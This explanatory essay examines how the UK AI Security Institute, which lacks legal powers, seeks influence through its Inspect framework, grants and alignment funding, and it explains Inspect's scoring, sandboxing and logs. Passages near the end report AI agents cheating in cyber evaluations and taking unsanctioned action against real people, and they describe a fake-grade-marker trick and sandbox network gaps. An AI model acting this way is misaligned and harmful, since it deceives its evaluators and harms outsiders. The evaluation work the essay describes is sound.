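# Open tools, grants and research funding as the UK AI Security Institute's means of influence without legal powers

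## The AI Security Institute and the powers it lacks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and studies their risks. Rishi Sunak's government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a government taskforce that started earlier that year with £100 million. AISI has more than a hundred technical specialists, who test some of the world's most capable AI models before public release but have no legal power over the companies that build them.

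The case for founding AISI was mostly that the government needed its own evidence about what AI models could do. In 2023, a government that wanted to know whether a new model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network had little to go on beyond the developer's own account. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers AISI's first year of work, sets out the institute's answer, which was to have a government team run its own tests. This would give ministers an empirical picture of what the systems could do, and people without a commercial stake would be checking the companies' claims. Working out how an AI-assisted attack might unfold also often requires sensitive information about methods and likely attackers, which state testers have and universities and charities usually lack.

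On 14 February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name to mark a focus on dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

### Its place in government, its staff and its money

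AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026. Andy Burnham became prime minister that July, abolished the department within days and shared out its work. The Cabinet Office announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that it would take over AISI, along with AI strategy and the use of AI across the public sector. The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, so the move brought AISI closer to the centre of government and to a new AI Taskforce, which Burnham set up to drive the government's overall AI strategy.

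Other parts of AI policy went elsewhere. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, traced AI adoption to the business department and the government's AI incubator to the culture department, and doubted that the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, would oversee much of it from day to day. Ball put AISI under the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, where the official announcement has the Cabinet Office. The difference is small in practice, since the new office takes in the core of the old one. (At the end of November AISI's own website still had it in the abolished department.)

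AISI's directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung as vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). To attract recruits, AISI's home page advertises its senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and a structure meant to let them work like a start-up. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI pays less than the companies do, but still count its recruitment of technical talent among its successes.

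On 24 October, HM Treasury announced AISI's most recent funding, an additional £120 million for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). This increase alone is larger than the original taskforce's initial funding. The same package included £165 million for defences against biological threats and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems, so AISI is one of several bodies through which the government now spends on AI security.

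### What testing a model involves

*Frontier developers*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software and explain a laboratory procedure. Nobody can tell from its design everything it will be able to do, so people have to test it.

An *evaluation* is a structured, repeatable test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In the simplest kind, which resembles an exam, testers ask the model a fixed set of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by subject specialists. The testers compare these grades with human experts' marks to check that the grader is reliable.

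Other evaluations give the model a task. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a format from computer-security competitions, testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system and give the model software tools to find it. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. The exercise can be a single small puzzle or a long chain of steps, which makes it useful for measuring how far a model can get without a person guiding it.

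Some questions about a model need human testers to answer them. Red-teamers are specialists who play the part of an adversary, trying to get dangerous help out of the model or to get round its safeguards (the measures meant to make it refuse). An uplift study measures what the model adds by comparing how well people do a task with its help and with ordinary tools such as an internet search. This work is slow and expensive, and *Early lessons* says it was not practical for every danger of concern.

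They planned instead to work in tiers. A light round of automated tests would take one or two weeks, including checks and a report. If the results were worrying, a fuller round with some manual work would take another one or two weeks, followed by several weeks of intensive red-teaming if needed. In that first year they concentrated on misuse (chemical and biological weapons and hacking), effects on society such as manipulation, models that act by themselves, and the strength of safeguards.

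No amount of testing can show that a model is safe. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the prompt or tools that would have brought it out. The AI Security Institute's account of that first year therefore described an independent evaluation as a snapshot, not a certificate of safety. Its staff admitted that they had a long way to go before they could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker might.

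*Pre-release access* is a developer's permission for an outside body to test a model before the public can use it. If testers find a hole in the safeguards, the developer can close it before members of the public have a chance to find and exploit it. The length of access also matters because the deeper tests take a long time. A developer that allows ten days will get the light round of tests and not much more.

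*Alignment research* is research on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. It differs from evaluation, though many of the same people do both. An evaluator might ask whether a model deceives the people who supervise it, while an alignment researcher would ask why training produced a model that does so and how to train one that doesn't, even in situations nobody thought to test. Developers do much of this research themselves, and academics and independent groups also do it when they have funding.

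### What AISI cannot do

AISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model or fix a fault, fine a developer that leaves a fault in place, or stop a release. Parliament would have to grant such powers, and it has passed no law on the safety of frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI "is not a regulator". It has no act to enforce, unlike Ofcom, the communications regulator, which enforces the Online Safety Act and can fine companies that break it. AI companies in Britain must obey general laws, such as those on data protection, but other bodies enforce these.

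Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model. The developer decides whether AISI sees it at all, and if so when, for how long and in what version (with the safeguards switched off, for example, so that testers can measure the underlying abilities). AISI's staff test the model and report that they found a way to make it give help with a chemical weapon that it is supposed to refuse. The developer can then repair the safeguard fully, repair it partly, or conclude that AISI has overstated the danger. After that, the developer chooses the release date. AISI's staff can argue their case at every stage, but the developer makes all of these decisions.

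Developers may still act on AISI's findings without being legally required to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, and a developer has obvious reasons to want a friendly government to tell it about a hole in its safeguards before a criminal exploits it. But the number of vulnerabilities found measures AISI's skill. Showing its influence would require knowing how many of them developers repaired, and how many they would have found and repaired anyway.

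AISI therefore relies on voluntary agreement. At the Bletchley summit, leading developers accepted in principle that governments should test new models before and after release. By the end of its first year, AISI had published results on four large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from major companies and had carried out several tests before release. Some of the cooperation is set out in writing, for example in a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. Such a memorandum records what the two sides intend to do and is not ordinarily legally binding. A developer that stopped cooperating would lose the benefit of AISI's testing and perhaps some goodwill from the UK government, but it would face no penalty. A developer's willingness is also not always enough to secure access. In the autumn of 2026, a request from the White House interrupted AISI's early access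 for 17 days.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister, Narayan (2026), recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan's lesson was that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws, which seems right. But AISI is unusual in having the experts and no law for them to apply, which is nearly the opposite of the factory inspectors' position, since they had a law but too few people to enforce it.

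AISI can advise its own government without anyone's permission. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* at the end of November, and Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the prime minister drew on AISI's findings the next day before a committee of senior MPs. AISI had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, that by February newer models had cut the doubling time to less than five months, and that the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Burnham told the MPs that the world was nearing "a dangerous tipping point" and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The prime minister plainly listens to AISI, but most of the companies whose conduct is at issue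 have their headquarters in the United States or China, and his alarm does not oblige them to act.

### Three things it gives away

Since its first year, AISI has also supplied resources that others can use. Inspect is a free, open-source software framework for writing, running and recording evaluations. The Systemic AI Safety Grants fund outside research on how to protect the institutions and infrastructure where people are deploying AI, rather than on how to fix the models themselves. The Alignment Project funds alignment research with money from AISI and other backers.

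| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Sunak's government founds the AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | AISI releases Inspect |
| May 2024 | AISI announces the Systemic AI Safety Grants |
| February 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 2025 | AISI awards the Systemic AI Safety Grants |
| July 2025 | AISI launches the Alignment Project |
| February 2026 | The Alignment Project makes its first awards |
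| July 2026 | Responsibility for AISI passes to the Cabinet Office |
| October 2026 | The Treasury announces an additional £120 million for AISI |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the standard tool of the whole testing industry, but they warn AISI against stretching its technical staff by funding research, which it already does.

Their worry is about staff time. A more basic doubt is whether open tools, grants and research funding change what frontier developers do. A developer can write its tests in Inspect and still release the model on the planned date. Its researchers can admire a paper that AISI funded and still train the next model as before. But the developer might also act differently because a good tool was available or because a funded researcher solved a problem that had been holding it up.

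## What it means for a state to have leverage without compelling anyone

If AISI's free software made a safety test easy, one developer might run the test when it would otherwise have skipped it. Another might run the same test because it feared that AISI would stop helping it if it refused. AISI would have changed what both companies did, but it would have leverage only over the one that feared a loss. A state can use that leverage to ask for something else later, but if it has only been useful, its future influence depends on being useful again.

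### Coercion, influence and leverage

*Influence* is any change in one party's conduct that would not have happened without another party's action. The definition is deliberately broad and includes orders, payments, good advice and even accidents. But identifying influence requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe directly. If a developer writes its tests in Inspect but would have written equally good ones with other software, AISI has gained a user without influencing the developer's testing.

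*Leverage* is influence that comes from being able to grant, withhold or alter something the other party wants. A landlord has leverage over a tenant who hopes to renew the lease. A neighbour who mentions a cheaper flat may have more influence on where the tenant lives, but has no leverage because the neighbour has nothing to take back. Leverage can also work when nobody exercises it. The tenant may keep the garden tidy for years without the landlord ever asking.

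*Coercion* is influence through the threat of a penalty. A threat, unlike an offer, leaves the other party worse off if it refuses. A developer that turned down £1 million to delay a release would be no worse off than before, whereas one that defied a legal ban would face a fine. The distinction becomes less clear as a company comes to rely on a benefit, because losing it feels more like a punishment. If a company had built its testing around AISI's staff and then learned that they would leave unless it postponed a release, it would feel threatened, even though AISI would only be declining to continue a favour.

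In the opening chapter of *Carrots, Sticks and Sermons* (1998), a much-cited book on how governments get their way, Vedung borrows a related division from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who sorted power by its means. Coercive power uses physical sanctions, remunerative power uses material rewards, and normative power uses symbols, such as esteem. Most of what AISI could withhold is material, but some is symbolic, because a company may want to say that a government institute has examined its model. AISI has itself limited the value of that symbol by refusing to treat its evaluations as certificates of safety.

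### AISI among the tools of government

Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, proposed in *The Tools of Government* (1983) that every policy instrument draws on one of four resources. Page and McLean (2025), in *Christopher Hood*, define "nodality" as the ability to give and receive information that comes from being at the centre of a network, and "authority" as the ability to give binding instructions and demand information. They define "treasure" as the ability to buy and finance things, and "organisation" as the ability to direct one's own employees and learn from them. Margetts (2015), who wrote a later version of the book with Hood, also counted land, buildings, equipment and computers as part of organisation.

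AISI has no authority over developers, but it has treasure, which it spends on grants, and organisation, in the form of engineers and testers. Inspect is a product of that organisation, though any effect it has on outsiders probably depends on nodality, because a tool that many people share puts its maker in touch with all of them. Margetts called nodality the cheapest of the four and the least oppressive to citizens, but also warned that governments no longer have it automatically. That is especially true in AI, where companies know more about their models than any ministry does, so AISI has had to earn a central position by making things that people want to use.

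Hood also held that a government can use each resource as an "effector", to change the world, and as a "detector", to learn what is going on in it. Through a call for grant proposals, AISI both funds research and learns from the proposals what researchers think is worth studying and what they are able to do. Users who report faults in Inspect likewise give AISI some idea of how other people test models.

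Vedung divides policy instruments into three classes by how much force the government uses: regulation (the stick), economic means (the carrot) and information (the sermon). Olejniczak, Kupiec and Wojtowicz (2025), in *Typology of Carrots, Sticks, and Sermons*, include grants and services in kind among the carrots, and stress that recipients can refuse them. AISI's grants are clearly carrots, while Inspect is harder to place. It resembles a service in kind, but a carrot in this scheme is a conditional transfer meant to bring about a particular activity, and AISI attaches no such condition to Inspect. It is not much of a sermon either, although any collection of ready-made tests reflects its makers' views about what deserves testing.

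A distinction that Vedung takes from the political scientist Charles Anderson fits better. Anderson put two possibilities between leaving people alone and regulating them. With "structured options", the government creates a programme that people may use or ignore as they see fit. With "biased options", it adds incentives and deterrents, so that people can still defy its wishes but pay a price for doing so. Inspect is a structured option: AISI has added a choice that did not exist before, and a developer that ignores it pays nothing. Leverage begins where the options become biased. (Vedung objected to Anderson's scheme on other grounds, mainly that doing nothing is hardly a tool.)

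None of these schemes deals well with cases where the government gives an incentive to one group to change the behaviour of another. The Systemic AI Safety Grants pay outside researchers, so if AISI aims to affect what OpenAI or Google DeepMind does, it can only hope that funding the researchers will influence the companies. Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* lists a category that comes closer, McDonnell and Elmore's "capacity building", in which government acts indirectly by making other people more able.

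Hood asked whether collecting policy tools was any more useful than collecting stamps. According to Page and McLean, he answered that the scheme probably had little practical use beyond making sense of complexity and perhaps getting policymakers to think harder. The labels help list what AISI offers, but they don't show whether anyone would change course to keep receiving it.

### Why a public good is hard to bargain with

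The economist Paul Samuelson gave the modern theory of public goods its mathematical form in a three-page paper of 1954. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, quotes its definition of a collective good as one where each person's consumption "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good". With a private good such as bread, the total is the sum of what each person eats:

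*X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ

With a collective good, everybody consumes the same total:

*X* = *x*₁ = *x*₂ = … = *x*ₙ

If a laboratory in London and another in Tokyo both download Inspect, each has the whole of it.

A shared good is worth making if its total value to everyone who uses it exceeds its cost. Suppose an improvement to a testing tool costs £100,000 and is worth £10,000 to each of thirty organisations. No single organisation would pay for it, even though it is worth £300,000 to them together. They could share the cost, but the economist Richard Musgrave explained in a 1939 footnote why they might not. When many people contribute, any one of them can pay less without noticeably reducing the supply, and if everybody reasons this way, the supply shrinks. Economists later called this free riding. It is the usual argument for state funding, and it applies fairly well to shared software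 for testing AI.

Samuelson's definition does not depend on whether a supplier can shut people out. Desmarais-Tremblay credits Musgrave with the first use, in 1969, of the two-part definition now found in textbooks. Under that definition, a *public good* is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can practicably be stopped from using. A good is *excludable* if its supplier can withhold it from people who do not meet the supplier's terms. A good can meet one part of the definition without the other. For example, a streamed film is no worse for having a million viewers, but the streaming company can still lock out anyone who hasn't paid.

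A supplier has leverage only if it can withhold something, and nobody can withhold a pure public good. The usual economic advice, as James Buchanan put it in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, is that once such a good exists, it is inefficient to exclude anyone from enjoying it. Any organisation that AISI shut out of Inspect would lose a benefit that AISI could provide at almost no cost. This is the best reason for AISI to give the software away, but doing so means it can't use access to bargain.

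P2P Foundation's *Advancing the Concept of Public Goods* argues that deliberate policy often makes goods public or private, whatever their natural properties. AISI could have kept Inspect on its own computers and admitted only approved users. Instead, it published the code under a licence that lets anybody use, change and pass it on, which made the published versions non-excludable.

Its other supplies differ a good deal in this respect:

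| What AISI supplies | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can AISI keep it from a particular party? | Hood's resource | Stick, carrot or sermon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published versions of Inspect | No | No | Organisation and nodality | Nearest to a carrot, but unconditional |
| Grant money | Yes | Yes | Treasure | Carrot |
| Computing time for researchers | Yes | Yes | Treasure or organisation | Carrot |
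| Attention from AISI's experts | Yes | Yes | Organisation | Carrot as practical help, sermon as advice |
| Published research that AISI paid for | No | No | Nodality | Sermon |

AISI decides which company gets an hour of its chemist's time, and no other company can use that hour. Grants are a mixed case because AISI can refuse to fund any applicant, but once a funded researcher publishes the results, even a developer that has never dealt with AISI can read them.

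### The argument for leverage

The case that supplying such goods gives AISI leverage over developers has four premises:

1. Developers value what AISI supplies.
2. They come to rely on it, so that replacing it would cost them something.
3. AISI can vary its terms or its design.
4. When AISI does so, or might, developers change how they build, test or release models, in the direction AISI wants.

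Reliance also limits how much AISI could ask for. Let *V* be what the good is worth to a developer, *A* what the best alternative is worth, and *c* the cost of doing as AISI asks. The developer has a reason to agree only if *c* is less than *V* − *A*. If a testing tool saves a company £2 million a year, and building its own would save it £1.5 million a year after development costs, the company will accept conditions that cost less than £500,000 a year. It will not delay the release of a model that earns more than that in a day. Even an extremely valuable good gives its supplier very little leverage if an alternative is worth nearly as much.

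A threat to withhold help must also be believable, and a developer can discount one that would hurt AISI as much as the developer. If AISI withdrew its testers from a company, the company would lose some free expertise, but the British government would lose its view of the company's next model. If AISI stopped paying for alignment research, it would lose research that it wants itself.

The third premise is hardest to defend in the case of Inspect. Developers may well value Inspect and build their testing around it, but AISI cannot recall the versions it has published, so the best alternative to getInspect from AISI is a free copy of the same software. This makes *A* almost equal to *V* in the inequality above. AISI can still change the design of future versions.

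AISI fully controls the terms of the Systemic AI Safety Grants, so the third premise holds. The problem is the first premise, because a university team studying how to protect a hospital or a bank may want the money badly, but a frontier developer has no particular reason to. AISI could cancel all of these grants without any developer losing something it was counting on, so any leverage they give AISI is over researchers.

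The Alignment Project does better on the first premise, since developers want alignment research for their own reasons. It does worse on the second, reliance, because developers have their own teams working on the same problems, and losing an outside source would slow some of their work but not stop it. Publication weakens the argument further, because AISI can set conditions for grant recipients but not for those who read the resulting papers. The second premise could become much stronger if a funded team found something that developers needed and could not reproduce without the team's continued help.

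### Influence that needs no withholding

AISI could still change what developers do even if the argument for leverage failed completely. One way is through defaults, the settings that software uses unless someone changes them. If a testing framework keeps a full record of every run by default, even users who never thought about record-keeping will have full records. Shared formats have a similar effect. When two organisations present their results in the same way, an outsider can compare them and notice if one has left something out.

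Inspect comes closest to giving AISI leverage through its default settings, which AISI can change in later versions. But a developer that dislikes a default can switch it off or keep using the older version. Defaults therefore work best where developers have no strong preference, such as the layout of a results file. They will do little to make a company publish a result it wants to hide.

Funding can shape what researchers study. If AISI pays for work on detecting when a model deceives its supervisors, more people will study deception, and a developer may adopt their method because it works, or hire the people who invented it. This influence is slow, and AISI cannot direct it very precisely. A developer is free to adopt methods that make its models more useful and ignore any that would delay those models.

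Free tools also help others test models. A university group, a newspaper with two programmers or a bank deciding which model to buy may be able to run evaluations that it could never have built from scratch. Unlike AISI, the bank can withhold a large contract from the developer. The leverage then belongs to the customer, and AISI has made that customer better informed. This seems the most promising of the indirect routes because the developer has a commercial reason to please the customer, but it depends on the customer caring about the results.

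The remaining effect is on the state itself. AISI's engineers learn how to examine models by building and maintaining tests, so if Parliament ever legislates, the government will already employ people with that skill. This matters more if companies cooperate mainly because they expect a law. AISI would gain the skill even if no developer ever used Inspect, so it is a reason to make the tool but only indirectly a reason to give it away.

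### The free GPS signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) shows that a good can be free and still excludable. The United States broadcasts the signal from its own satellites and charges nobody for it, and adding a receiver leaves no less for the others. Yet for years it deliberately made the public signal less accurate. *Selective Availability*, a page on the US government's GPS website, describes this practice as an intentional degradation for reasons of national security. Military receivers had encryption keys that removed the error, and they were accurate to about 21 metres, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). Civilians could count on accuracy of about 100 metres, according to *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, which predicted that this would improve to within 20 metres once the degradation stopped.

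The first three premises of the argument for leverage held fairly well for GPS. By 2000 it had more than four million users and a market worth $8 billion a year, according to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000). Many of those users had no easy alternative, and the American government could vary the quality of the signal at will.

GPS users responded mostly by making themselves less dependent on the American government's goodwill. Engineers set up reference stations at precisely surveyed points. Each station compared the distances implied by the satellites' signals with the correct distances and broadcast corrections to nearby receivers. One of the networks belonged to the US Coast Guard, so one part of the government was correcting a signal that another part was degrading. Lopez, reporting on a study for Congress, wrote that the degradation fed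 foreign doubts about whether America would keep offering GPS to the world.

European governments went further and planned their own system, Galileo. A European Commission paper of February 1999, summarised on the European Union's legal database EUR-Lex, treated dependence on GPS as a strategic problem because the system was outside European control. President Clinton ended the degradation in May 2000, and in 2007 the US government decided to buy its next satellites without the feature, but Europe continued with Galileo. *Why Europe needs Galileo*, which the European Space Agency published when the system was nearly ready for its first tests in orbit, still gave European independence as the chief reason for building it. The degradation had made matters worse, but the Europeans' main worry was that a foreign government ran the satellites.

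The United States was trying to deny accuracy to its enemies and asked ordinary users for nothing in return, so the case is weak evidence of how those users would have responded to a bargain. It is better evidence that users who rely on a supplier able to degrade its product have a reason to find another, and the richest users are the most able to do so. Frontier developers are rich, so they might well have declined to build anything on Inspect if AISI had kept the power to switch it off.

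GPS also gained influence from being free. The White House attributed GPS's position as the global standard to the fact that the signal and the specification for building receivers cost nothing. The government was praising its own policy, but the explanation is plausible, since any manufacturer could make a receiver without asking permission. It is hard to have both the influence of being everybody's standard and the leverage of being able to refuse people. The United States came closest by replacing worldwide degradation of the signal with the ability to deny it in a particular region, which left most users undisturbed.

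The American government can switch off GPS in a region because receivers need a continuous signal from it. AISI can't switch off Inspect in the same way, because users run copies on their own computers.

### Grants with conditions about data

A research grant that obliges the recipient to share data mixes leverage with a public good. A funder might offer a laboratory £500,000 on condition that it puts its measurements in an open archive within a year. Because the funder can withhold the money from a laboratory that refuses, it can obtain data that the laboratory might have preferred to keep to itself. Once in the archive, the data are open to everybody, including people who would never have agreed to the condition.

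This is real leverage, but it weakens as the grant is paid out. A funder that pays in instalments can withhold the next one. After the last payment, it has to rely on the laboratory's hope of another grant or go to court over the agreement. A court order is coercion, though the laboratory accepted that possibility when it signed. The freedom to refuse can also be quite limited, because a researcher in a field with one funder may have to leave the field after saying no.

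AISI could use such conditions to make grantees publish their methods, share their code or save their results in a common format. It could not use them to get access to a developer's files, because a university can promise only its own data. A condition would bind a developer only if the developer wanted something under the agreement. AISI might, for instance, reserve a project's results for companies that shared comparable data of their own. That would give it some leverage over any developer that wanted the results badly enough, but anyone with nothing to trade, including most academics, would not get them.

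### If AISI deleted Inspect tomorrow

AISI would be very unlikely to gain even an extra day of pre-release access to a model by deleting the Inspect repository, which holds the code and the history of its changes, and offering to restore it in exchange. If it did this, some automated systems that fetch the code from the repository would fail. But people who had already installed Inspect would still have it, and many programmers would have complete copies of the repository, including its history. The licence allows any of them to put a copy online, and somebody would probably do so within hours. Existing tests would continue to run.

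If AISI withdrew Inspect, users would stop trusting it to maintain shared software. The common format might also break up if several groups published rival copies and developed them in different directions. But AISI would keep much of the influence it already had, because testers would keep the habits they had learned from Inspect and old results would stay in the format AISI chose. This suggests that the influence never depended on the power to take Inspect away.

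The result changes somewhat if AISI leaves the code where it is but stops working on it. As new models come out and their makers change how other software connects to them, an unmaintained tool gradually stops working. Maintenance takes skilled people, and AISI can decide what they work on. By offering to fix one problem before another, or to add a feature that a particular company wants, it could gain a small amount of leverage, worth at most what the company would spend doing the work itself. For a frontier developer, that is the cost of a few engineers. A four-person university group would find it much harder to replace AISI's engineers, but it has no model to release and nothing that AISI needs.

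## Inspect: how the evaluation framework works

Inspect is a package for the programming language Python. A tester installs it with one command and starts an evaluation with another, naming the test and the model. It can connect to models from more than 20 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to models on the tester's own machine. Without such a tool, each team has to write its own code to send questions to a model, recover from dropped connections, mark the answers and keep records.

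### From a question to a log

According to the front page of AISI's *Inspect* documentation, an evaluation in the framework has three main parts. A dataset holds the questions, a solver gets an answer to each one, and a scorer marks the answers.

The dataset is usually a table, with one column for the prompts given to the model and another for the right answers or guidance for the marker. In an example from AISI's *Tutorial*, the question is how to store passwords securely, and the target answer names two ways to scramble them so that a thief can't read them. Testers can load a table from their own files or from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data and models.

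The simplest solver sends the question to the model and collects the reply. For the password question, the solver first tells the model that it is a security expert and should answer in a few words. A tester can also write a solver that offers a hint if the model asks for one.

Harder tests use an agent as the solver. An agent is a model that works in a loop, where it chooses a step, uses a tool and then uses the result to choose the next step. The tools are small programs that, for example, run commands, edit files or search the web. AISI's sample capture-the-flag exercise gives the model a command line and Python, three attempts to submit the flag, and a limit of 30 messages. Testers who want to test a finished product can use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as the solver.

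An agent that can run commands could damage the tester's computer or attack someone else's. Inspect can therefore run the commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The built-in sandbox uses Docker, which creates containers, closed-off parts of a computer with their own files. Each question gets its own container, so one attempt can't interfere with another. AISI also maintains add-ons for virtual machines and for large clusters of computers.

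AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that a sandbox encloses only part of an evaluation. The tools' code runs outside the container, and only the commands they pass to it run inside, so a web-search tool, for instance, can still reach the internet. AISI also warns that a capable model may gain full administrative control of its container. When AISI described its sandboxing add-ons in August 2025, its main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. A year later, AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* listed a worse incident, in which agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

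The scorer then compares each answer with the target. For a capture-the-flag exercise, it only checks whether the flag appears in the answer. For open-ended questions, it makes a second call to a model to grade the answer.

Finally, Inspect writes a log. According to AISI's *Log Files*, the log includes the model, the settings, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that models read and wrote, and every question with its answer, target and score. An agent's log also has a transcript of its steps. If a tester uses Inspect's editing function to correct a score, the log keeps both the original and the new score, with the editor's name and reason.

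These records matter because a pass rate doesn't show why a model passed or failed. A model might fail because it refused to try or because the environment was broken, and it might pass by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* draws on 6,390 records from nine models, each run ten times on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. Reading thousands of such transcripts by hand is impractical, so a companion tool, Inspect Scout, uses a model to answer a question about each one, such as whether the agent refused the request.

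### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a test has 100 questions with answers of one or two words, and a model gets 70 right. (All the results in this example are invented.) Inspect's output gives an accuracy of 0.70 and a standard error, which estimates how much the score would typically vary if the testers drew a different 100 questions of the same kind. With *p* as the proportion correct and *n* as the number of questions:

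SE ≈ √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.046

The standard error is therefore about 4.6 percentage points. The method that AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends for right-or-wrong answers gives a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 78%. Another model that got 75 right would not be clearly better. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

The formula treats the questions as independent. If the test consisted of 20 passages with five questions on each, a model that misread a passage might get all five wrong. If it always got either all or none of a passage's questions right, the testers would in effect have only 20 results, and the standard error would be about 10 points. Inspect can correct for this grouping, but the tester has to request it.

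The score also depends on what counts as a right answer. The 70 came from the "includes" scorer, which accepts the target anywhere in the reply. AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes stricter ones. The "match" scorer normally requires the target at the end of the reply, and "exact" requires a reply that contains nothing else. Suppose the model gave the answer and then explained it in 8 of the 70 correct replies, and put the answer at the end of a full sentence in 21 others. The same replies would then score 62 with "match" and 41 with "exact".

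A small change to the prompt would move the scores again. If the tester added "Reply with the answer and nothing else", the model might get a couple more questions wrong because it could no longer reason its way to the answer, but nearly all of its replies would now satisfy the strictest scorer:

| Prompt | "Includes" | "Match" | "Exact" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 70 | 62 | 41 |
| Question plus "Reply with the answer and nothing else" | 68 | 68 | 67 |

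The model's score could be anywhere from 41% to 70%, even though its knowledge stays the same. The standard error doesn't reflect this because it measures only the variation that comes from sampling the questions. Neither the strictest scorer nor the most lenient is always the fairest. For example, "includes" gives full marks to the reply "Paris or Lyon" when the answer is Paris. The format of a number can also matter. According to AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, an answer of "60%" fails a numeric match with 60 because it might mean 0.6.

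Missing grades can distort the reported accuracy. Under AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a reply counts as wrong if the scorer can't extract an answer in the required format, but if a grading model doesn't return a usable grade, Inspect leaves the question out. Suppose the grader failed on 10 of 100 questions and passed 65 of the other 90. The reported accuracy would be 72%, but it would be 65% if the ten counted as wrong. The log includes the number of questions left out, but readers can see it only if the tester publishes it.

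Testers often run each question several times, and Inspect reports the average score unless they choose another measure. If a model had a 70% chance of success on each attempt, its average over five attempts would be about 70%. Its chance of succeeding at least once would be 99.8% (1 − 0.3⁵), and its chance of succeeding all five times would be 17% (0.7⁵). The 99.8% is more relevant to someone worried about a hacker who can keep trying, while the 17% is more relevant to a bank that needs the model to work every time.

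### The settings that testers inherit

When a test needs a model as grader, Inspect by default uses the model under test to grade its own answers. The model is given the target answer, but if it misunderstood the question, it may well misunderstand the grading too. AISI's *Model Grading* explains how to choose a different grader, use a panel of graders, or make the run fail if nobody has chosen a grader. It also warns that graders normally run with some randomness, so borderline grades can change from one run to the next.

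Inspect's standard grading instructions also guard against cheating. A model could end its answer with a fake marker that appears to close the answer, followed by a top grade. The instructions put a random code on the real markers, and Inspect creates the code after the model has answered, so the model can't copy it. Testers who write new instructions have to include the code themselves.

The sandbox has a similar weakness. If the tester supplies no Docker configuration, Inspect generates one that cuts the container off from any network. But a tester's own configuration completely replaces the generated one, and Docker allows outgoing internet access by default. Inspect's safe default therefore protects beginners but not people who customise their sandboxes, who are probably running the more complicated tests.

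Limits on an agent's effort also affect the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the cap on computing changed the measured ability of agents and even how fast that ability appeared to be growing. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* put the increase in success rates at up to 25 percent across seven benchmarks. A message limit set to save money can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is. Better prompts and tools can matter as much. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing for training would.

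Updates can change scores as well. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the 6 October release fixed an error that gave perfect marks on questions where the target became blank after Inspect tidied up the text. Three days later, another release changed the order in which some tests present words and images to a model, with a warning that "baselines may shift on rerun". Two laboratories can therefore run what looks like the same test and get different results because one hasn't updated Inspect.

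The defaults probably most affect the numbers that small teams report, since a frontier developer has engineers who know what each setting does. Anyone who receives the log can at least see many of the tester's choices.

### The licence and the people who maintain the code

Inspect has an MIT licence, according to VIPS's *Inspect AI*. This permissive open-source licence lets anyone, including a company, use, alter, share or sell the code, provided that they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. They don't have to publish their changes or tell AISI about them. A developer could keep a private version with different defaults, or publish a separate version, known as a fork, and invite others to use that instead.

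AISI could have chosen a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code. This would have kept more improvements public, but some company lawyers would have advised against using Inspect.

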